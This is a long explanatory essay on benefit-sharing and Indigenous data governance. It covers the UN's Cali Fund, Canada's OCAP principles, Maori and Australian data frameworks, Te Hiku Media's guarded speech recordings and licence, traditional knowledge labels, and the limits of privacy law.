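The UN has already tried benefit-sharing for one kind of data. Digital sequence information is the genetic code of plants, animals and microbes in digital form, and much of it is free in public databases. A company can use a sequence from a rainforest plant to develop a medicine without visiting the forest or asking anyone who lives there. In November 2024, countries meeting in Cali, Colombia, created a fund that companies profiting from such data would pay into.

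Under the UN biodiversity fund's design, companies in sectors such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics and plant breeding should pay 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue, so they don't have to trace value back to the source of each genetic sequence. At least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. According to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), the designers mentioned possibly raising $1 billion a year.

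By October 2026 the Cali Fund had received $7,085: $5,000 from the British company Prozomix, $1,000 from the British company TierraViva AI, and $1,085 from the Belgian company E-BIOM. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) lists only TierraViva AI's $1,000, $7 in interest and a $10 fee by the end of 2025. The fund had not distributed any money.

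The main reason is that companies don't have to pay. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. No country has a law that encourages payment, according to Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet. Companies also worry about paying twice, once to the fund and again under a national law, and want assurances about how the fund would spend the money.

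The pharmaceutical industry also objects to the design. Its international federation says the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines. Sherrington and Healy (2026) report in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, based on documents, that the federation lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. Some of the industry's complaints may be reasonable, but they don't explain why companies in other sectors haven't paid either.

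At a preparatory meeting in Nairobi, many developing countries also complained about a lack of transparency in how officials had set up the fund, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 12 August 2026* (2026).

When the next biodiversity conference ended in Yerevan on 31 October 2026, the fund was still "nearly empty", according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the payment rates indicative rather than mandatory. It would let the fund make early payments once it holds $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the pace of the fund's first 20 months.

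Even if the fund raised $1 billion a year and gave half to Indigenous peoples and local communities, that would be only about $1 a year for each of the world's 476 million Indigenous people. Under the draft, 90% of that half would go to communities in developing countries and countries in transition. The money could reach them through governments or through institutions the communities choose, but always in line with national law, so a government that doesn't recognise a people could stop that people's institutions from receiving any of it.

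Benefit-sharing has worked better where someone controls access to the material. Under a 2011 World Health Organization agreement, companies that use the organization's network of flu laboratories pay a total of about $28 million a year, and the laboratories supply virus samples to companies under contract. Nobody has that kind of leverage over genetic sequences in open databases or over recordings that companies have already copied from the internet.

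A compulsory levy could make up for this. A government could charge AI companies 0.1% of their revenue for using the world's languages and cultures, so a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay $20 million a year. The levy would avoid the Cali Fund's main weakness, and companies wouldn't need to identify the origin of every recording. But a people that had refused to let its stories be used in a model would be paid for their use anyway.

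## Data governance run by Indigenous peoples themselves

AI companies would pay a levy only after they had taken the data. Some Indigenous peoples have instead set up arrangements that let them decide whether to allow collection or reuse before it happens. These arrangements rely on research ethics rules, agreements with governments, contracts, or the community keeping recordings in its own building, and none of them began as data protection law.

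### The First Nations principles in Canada

In 1994 the Canadian government launched three large national surveys that left out people living on First Nations reserves. First Nations responded with a health survey of their own, and in 1998 its steering committee set out rules for the data. They became known as OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession:

- **Ownership.** A First Nation collectively owns the information about itself.
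- **Control.** It can direct every stage of research that affects it, from the choice of question to publication.
- **Access.** It can obtain data about itself wherever that data is, and decide who else may see it.
- **Possession.** It keeps the data itself or with an organisation it trusts.

Possession matters most in practice. A ministry that holds a First Nation's data can promise to ask the Nation before releasing it, but a later minister may break that promise, and a journalist may get the data through a freedom of information request.

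The First Nations Information Governance Centre, founded in 2010 with a mandate from First Nations chiefs, applies OCAP to its own surveys and teaches it to outsiders. Its third regional health survey covered nearly 24,000 people in about 250 communities. The centre has also registered OCAP as a trademark, which helps it object when a university wrongly claims to follow the principles.

No Canadian statute makes OCAP binding on everyone. Much of its force comes from the federal research agencies, which require the universities they fund to follow an ethics policy with a chapter on Indigenous peoples. Researchers must normally engage with a community if their project is likely to affect its welfare. Engagement can fall short of asking for the community's consent, so a First Nation is in a stronger position if it also holds the data.

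*Indigenous data governance approaches applied in research using routinely collected health data* (Engstrom, Lobo and colleagues, 2024) describes two Canadian studies in which First Nations bodies helped govern the data. A data committee of the Chiefs of Ontario helped review whether a study of hepatitis C costs complied with OCAP. The Sioux Lookout First Nations Health Authority supervised a study of kidney disease and maintained its data.

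Both studies went ahead. The best-known refusal in the United States is the Navajo Nation's 2002 moratorium on genetic research. The Navajo Nation is a government with its own laws and research review board, so its refusal didn't depend on a university's ethics policy. But its authority is largely territorial. A Navajo woman in Phoenix can still mail a saliva sample to a commercial DNA company, and the results may reveal something about relatives who would have refused.

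### The Māori model and the New Zealand government

New Zealand's 2018 census missed 16% of the population and nearly a third of Māori, according to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024). The statistics office filled the gaps with records from other agencies. In 2025 the government announced that such records would replace the traditional census from 2030. Avoiding hospitals, schools and the tax office is much harder than leaving a census form blank, so the rules for reusing those institutions' records now matter more.

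In 2023, Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that runs data projects for the national forum of tribal leaders, published the Māori Data Governance Model, which Māori data experts wrote for the whole public service. It covers every stage from data collection and classification to storage, reuse and return. Under the model, if a ministry wanted to link school and hospital records to predict which children will need help, Māori would share in the decision to link the records, not just comment on the finished tool.

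The model builds on earlier principles of Māori data sovereignty, which BIOSCI738's *Respectful Handling of Data* reproduces. Under these principles, analysis that stigmatises Māori may be a collective harm even if it names nobody, and vaguer consent requires stronger governance. The governance requirement is a sensible answer to broad consent forms like the one the Havasupai signed, because it doesn't require researchers to predict every future use.

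The model's weakness is that no law obliges a ministry to use it, although Te Kāhui Raraunga has a relationship agreement with the statistics office. The trust told the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples that use of the model remained limited, particularly in government, and that people outside Māori communities still controlled a large amount of Māori data. Tahu Kukutai, who helped write the model, had expected something like this. She told The Spinoff in 2022 that "Government has a hard time [giving up] control and stepping aside."

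In *Brief of Evidence of Professor Tahu Kukutai* (2025), written for the Waitangi Tribunal, Kukutai urged the Crown to use and fund the model. Her evidence concerned Māori women, who are often missing from official figures because agencies publish results by sex or by ethnicity but not by both. She wanted Māori to govern the data the state already held, rather than have the state simply collect more or publish detailed figures for anyone to use.

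Tribes have had more success with tools they run themselves. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they used Te Whata, Te Kāhui Raraunga's data platform, to see Māori vaccination rates in small blocks of neighbourhoods and decide where to send their outreach workers. Most of the platform's data still comes from government agencies, so the tribes had more control over how the data was used than over where it came from.

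Mathieson (2026) reports in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* that Te Kāhui Raraunga has since launched a storage network for Māori organisations that is independent of government. NBR's *Māori data finds its fortress* reports that the network has seven sites and room for 11 petabytes. That would hold about 95 million hours of ordinary speech recordings, so Māori have enough disk space. It is harder to get ministries to hand over data, or at least a share in decisions about it.

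### Australia's framework for government data

Australia's federal government published its Framework for Governance of Indigenous Data in May 2024, after designing it with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander partners. Through the framework, the government asks federal agencies to partner with Indigenous people on data, build the skills both sides need for this, tell communities what data the agencies hold, and make the data system more inclusive.

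The agencies' duty to tell communities what data they hold matters because a community can't ask for data it doesn't know exists. If a health department publishes a list of its datasets about a region, an Aboriginal medical service there can at least see what to request.

The framework is guidance for officials and gives communities no right they could enforce in court. Its cautiously worded name refers to the governance of Indigenous data, which agencies can carry out while keeping the data. In early 2024 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had recommended that Australia's national agreement with Indigenous organisations explicitly recognise Indigenous data sovereignty.

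The framework is too new to have produced a well-known decision, but a project that began about a decade earlier shows what its supporters hope for. In Bourke, a town in New South Wales, agencies gave the Aboriginal-led project Maranguka figures on crime, schooling and health. The figures showed that many residents were getting into trouble for driving without a licence, and the community backed a programme to help people get one. The police already had the figures, but local people were better placed to see that part of the problem was access to lessons and paperwork. The arrangement gave the community no power to stop the police from using the same figures in other ways.

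### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster in New Zealand's far north that belongs to five tribes. It started as a radio station in 1990 and spent decades recording elders who spoke Māori as their first language. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of audio. Transcribing it by hand was slow, so Te Hiku decided to teach a computer to do it. In 2018 it held a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, producing some 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days.

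*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) reports that Te Hiku refused companies' offers to buy its recordings. The American translation firm Lionbridge was among the companies looking for Māori speech.

Te Hiku refused partly because it doesn't think it owns the recordings. Its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes the broadcaster as a *kaitiaki*, or guardian, with duties to the speakers, their families and their descendants. A guardian may let others use something but has no right to sell it. Any benefit should return to the people the data came from, and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that every Te Hiku product must benefit Māori.

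Te Hiku also decided against giving the data to everyone. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022) argued that privileged groups may benefit more from openly shared resources. He compared Common Voice, a public collection of voice recordings that anyone can use for any purpose, to the museums that filled with Indigenous artefacts in the eighteenth century. The comparison is harsh, since people volunteer their voices to Common Voice, but he has a point about who gains. A company with thousands of processors can turn a free dataset into a product within weeks, while a tribal radio station may not be able to afford the computers to do the same.

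Te Hiku's position has Māori critics too. Karaitiana Taiuru, who writes on Māori and technology, praises the broadcaster's work but says it had a conflict of interest when it spoke out against Lionbridge. Te Hiku was building its own speech tools, so it stood to benefit if a rival couldn't get data. Its reasons may still be true, but "the community refused" is shorthand for a decision by one organisation, although five tribes back it.

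Te Hiku Media's tools come with a "Kaitiakitanga licence", named after the Māori word for guardianship. Kukutai explains that anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku's speech system must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text and speech. The *Kaitiakitanga License* for its transcription service leaves guardianship of audio with whoever uploaded it. Its pronunciation app keeps recordings on the user's phone unless the user shares them.

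Māori speakers still have speech technology despite refusing the companies. In 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia reported that Te Hiku's models transcribed Māori with 92% accuracy. *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that a second group, at the University of Waikato, is building voice tools for particular dialects because it believes a single standard voice would lose much of the language's richness. A global company would have little commercial reason to make a separate voice for each dialect.

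### Labels that travel with the data

Many Indigenous peoples cannot withhold their recordings because a museum or university took them long ago. Traditional knowledge labels, run by the organisation Local Contexts, are meant for this situation. They are digital tags that a community writes for items in somebody else's collection.

The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, put labels on wax cylinder recordings of their songs, which were made in 1890 and are held by the Library of Congress. They use the labels to tell listeners to credit the Passamaquoddy, to use the recordings for education and not to make money from them. The library still has the cylinders, but its catalogue entries now include the Passamaquoddy's own account of what the songs are and how to treat them.

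A related set of ten labels covers plants, animals and genetic data. In New Zealand, three tribes have applied them to a nationally important biodiversity database, and another tribe has labelled DNA samples that a commercial laboratory collected from the environment. A community can use a label to show that it has conditions for use, or that it is open to commercial offers. The second kind may be useful because a company that wants to behave well often doesn't know whom to ask.

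Kukutai states that the labels are not legally enforceable. They are also easily lost when data moves. Suppose a tribe labels the DNA sequence of a medicinal plant. A second database copies the sequence without the label, and a drug company downloads it from there. The company may break the tribe's conditions without knowing they exist.

In 2025 the IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the Wi-Fi standard, released a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data. It specifies what information about a people's relationship to the data should accompany the data, so that different databases can record and pass on the same details. In the plant example, the second database would have fields for the tribe's name and conditions, and would copy them along with the sequence. The practice is voluntary and too recent to have a record of decisions made under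 it. It would have much more effect if a journal or research funder rejected data without this information.

### How often researchers follow such rules

Engstrom and colleagues provide the best figures on how common Indigenous governance is in research that uses Indigenous people's existing health records. They found 85 such studies published between 2013 and 2022 that met their criteria.

| What the study described | Studies | Share |
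|---|---|---|
| Involving Indigenous people or communities | 65 | 76% |
| Approval from an Indigenous ethics committee | 35 | 41% |
| Any aspect of data sovereignty | 35 | 41% |
| Indigenous guiding principles, such as OCAP | 18 | 21% |

The third row overstates Indigenous control of data, because 18 of its studies described how state health services kept control. Only 15, about 18% of all 85 studies, described Indigenous control, which is what Indigenous data sovereignty is supposed to mean.

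Some researchers may have followed such rules without mentioning them, in which case the true share is higher. The share of studies discussing data sovereignty rose from 10% in 2013–2015 to 63% in 2020–2022, but partly because journals now require a statement on who can see the data. The sample also leaves out studies in which Indigenous people were less than 90% of the participants, such as a national cancer study that includes a few thousand Māori patients. Researchers on a study like that probably have less reason to think about Māori governance. All 85 studies came from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand, so the sample provides no evidence about India or Kenya.

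### Contracts and the open web

Each arrangement leaves some people free to ignore it:

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| First Nations principles | Researchers who need federal grants or data that First Nations hold | A company that gets its data elsewhere |
| Māori model | Nobody by law | Any ministry |
| Australian framework | Federal officials, as guidance | State governments and companies |
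| Te Hiku's licence | Anyone who signs it | Anyone who gets Māori speech another way |
| Labels and the IEEE standard | Users whose funder or contract requires them to comply | Everyone else |

If a start-up signs Te Hiku's agreement, then saves the transcripts and uses them to train its own Māori model, Te Hiku can cut off its access and sue. But if the start-up passes the transcripts to a second company, Te Hiku would need some other legal claim against that company, because it never signed the agreement.

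Companies that scrape the web can collect data without going through a start-up. OpenAI had no contract with Te Hiku when it trained Whisper on more than a thousand hours of audio labelled as Māori. It has not published a list of the recordings, so Te Hiku can't tell whether its broadcasts are among them. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) called a single model for many languages ground-breaking but objected to how OpenAI had built it. In *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, Chandran (2023) found similar worries among other Indigenous technologists. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs Te Hiku, told Context that generative AI could "absolutely assist" in reviving languages, but that a non-Māori organisation releasing such a model was concerning.

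One approach is to keep the data off the open web. The Māori company Āhau makes an app in which families record their genealogy, which many Māori consider sacred. The app encrypts these records and stores them on the family's own devices or on a computer that their kinship group runs. Āhau has no central database that anyone could scrape or order the company to hand over.

Restricting access suits genealogy better than language. About 84% of the members of Te Hiku's five tribes live outside the far north, and many of them hear their dialect mainly online. If Te Hiku blocked access to all its material, it would shut out these members as well as OpenAI. Te Hiku itself acknowledges that communities that withhold knowledge for fear of misuse may end up keeping it from their own people.

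Another response is to demand deletion after data has been taken. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of Indigenous languages in Canada, forbids unauthorised data mining. Azin and colleagues report that in one case it demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. Such a demand can work because repositories can be contacted and often have a complaints procedure, but it is harder to remove data from a model that has already learned from it.

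### Recognition and money

New Zealand is an unusually good place to try Indigenous-run data governance. Māori are about 17% of the population, the Treaty of Waitangi gives their claims a legal basis, and many tribes have assets from settlements with the Crown. Even so, Te Hiku relied on state funding. A government language fund paid for its first speech project, and in 2019 it won research funding of about NZ$13 million over seven years. It was the only community-led applicant outside the universities that programme funded.

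Most Indigenous peoples have much less. Kukutai told the Tribunal that in the 2005–2014 census round, only 45% of census-taking countries with Indigenous peoples identified them. A people will struggle to sign a data agreement with a government that doesn't count them. The Expert Mechanism adds that funders' rules on eligibility and institutional affiliation often exclude Indigenous applicants, who then depend on outside researchers.

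Cheaper arrangements exist in the Global South. Indigenous peoples have developed a community-based system for monitoring their land, knowledge and rights. It was piloted in the Philippines in 1994 and now runs in 13 countries, including Bangladesh, Kenya and Peru. Communities can also use the Indigenous Navigator, a set of survey tools, to check whether governments respect their rights, and each community decides whether to publish its results. In principle, communities can use either without a state's permission, though a government can make such work dangerous. Both give a people its own evidence, for example in a land dispute, but no power over the data that a ministry or company already has.

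### Restrictions and open science

There are good arguments for open science. Other researchers can check a result only if they can see the data, and a widely used dataset may lead to discoveries its collectors never thought of. If Māori recordings were freely available, a Māori student in London could build a tool that Te Hiku hadn't considered.

However, health researchers already restrict much of their data to protect patients. Fourteen of the studies in Engstrom and colleagues' review could not share data publicly, and 11 said others could apply for it. A tribal committee can run the same kind of application process. This would delay research, and there is a risk that a committee will refuse a study because it expects unwelcome findings. A deadline, written reasons and a right to apply again would reduce that risk while leaving the decision with the tribe.

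Such rules have to suit the people concerned. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* warns against treating any framework as a model for all Indigenous peoples. OCAP belongs to First Nations, while the Métis, another Indigenous people in Canada, use a version that replaces "possession" with "stewardship".

### What data protection law contributed

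Data protection law, which generally covers identifiable living people, was mostly irrelevant to the decisions above. Bourke's crime figures and the Māori vaccination rates were aggregate data, the Passamaquoddy singers of 1890 were long dead, and plants have no privacy rights. New Zealand's Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy, as Kukutai notes, so it gave Te Hiku no grounds for turning companies away. The Act would have let an individual speaker decide for herself whether to sell recordings of her voice to Lionbridge.

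Privacy law sometimes limited Indigenous peoples' access to data about their own people. Tribes could see vaccination rates on Te Whata, but when a Māori health agency asked for the names of unvaccinated people, the health ministry refused on privacy grounds and the agency had to go to court twice. Canada's Privacy Act is more helpful in one narrow case, letting federal bodies give personal information to First Nations researching their claims against the state.

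Collective approval is also useful in health research because the law can let researchers waive consent and use patients' records without asking them. Of the 28 studies in the review that described their approach to consent, 15 had a waiver and only nine had asked each person. Where a waiver applies, a tribal health board may be the only body outside the research system that can refuse permission.

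Individual rights are most useful inside these arrangements, because a speaker whom Te Hiku's guardianship protects from outside companies may also disagree with Te Hiku. New Zealand's Privacy Act lets her ask for a copy of her recording and request corrections to the details kept with it. Under the GDPR, she could also withdraw her consent and normally have the recording deleted, even if the tribes wanted to keep it for their grandchildren.
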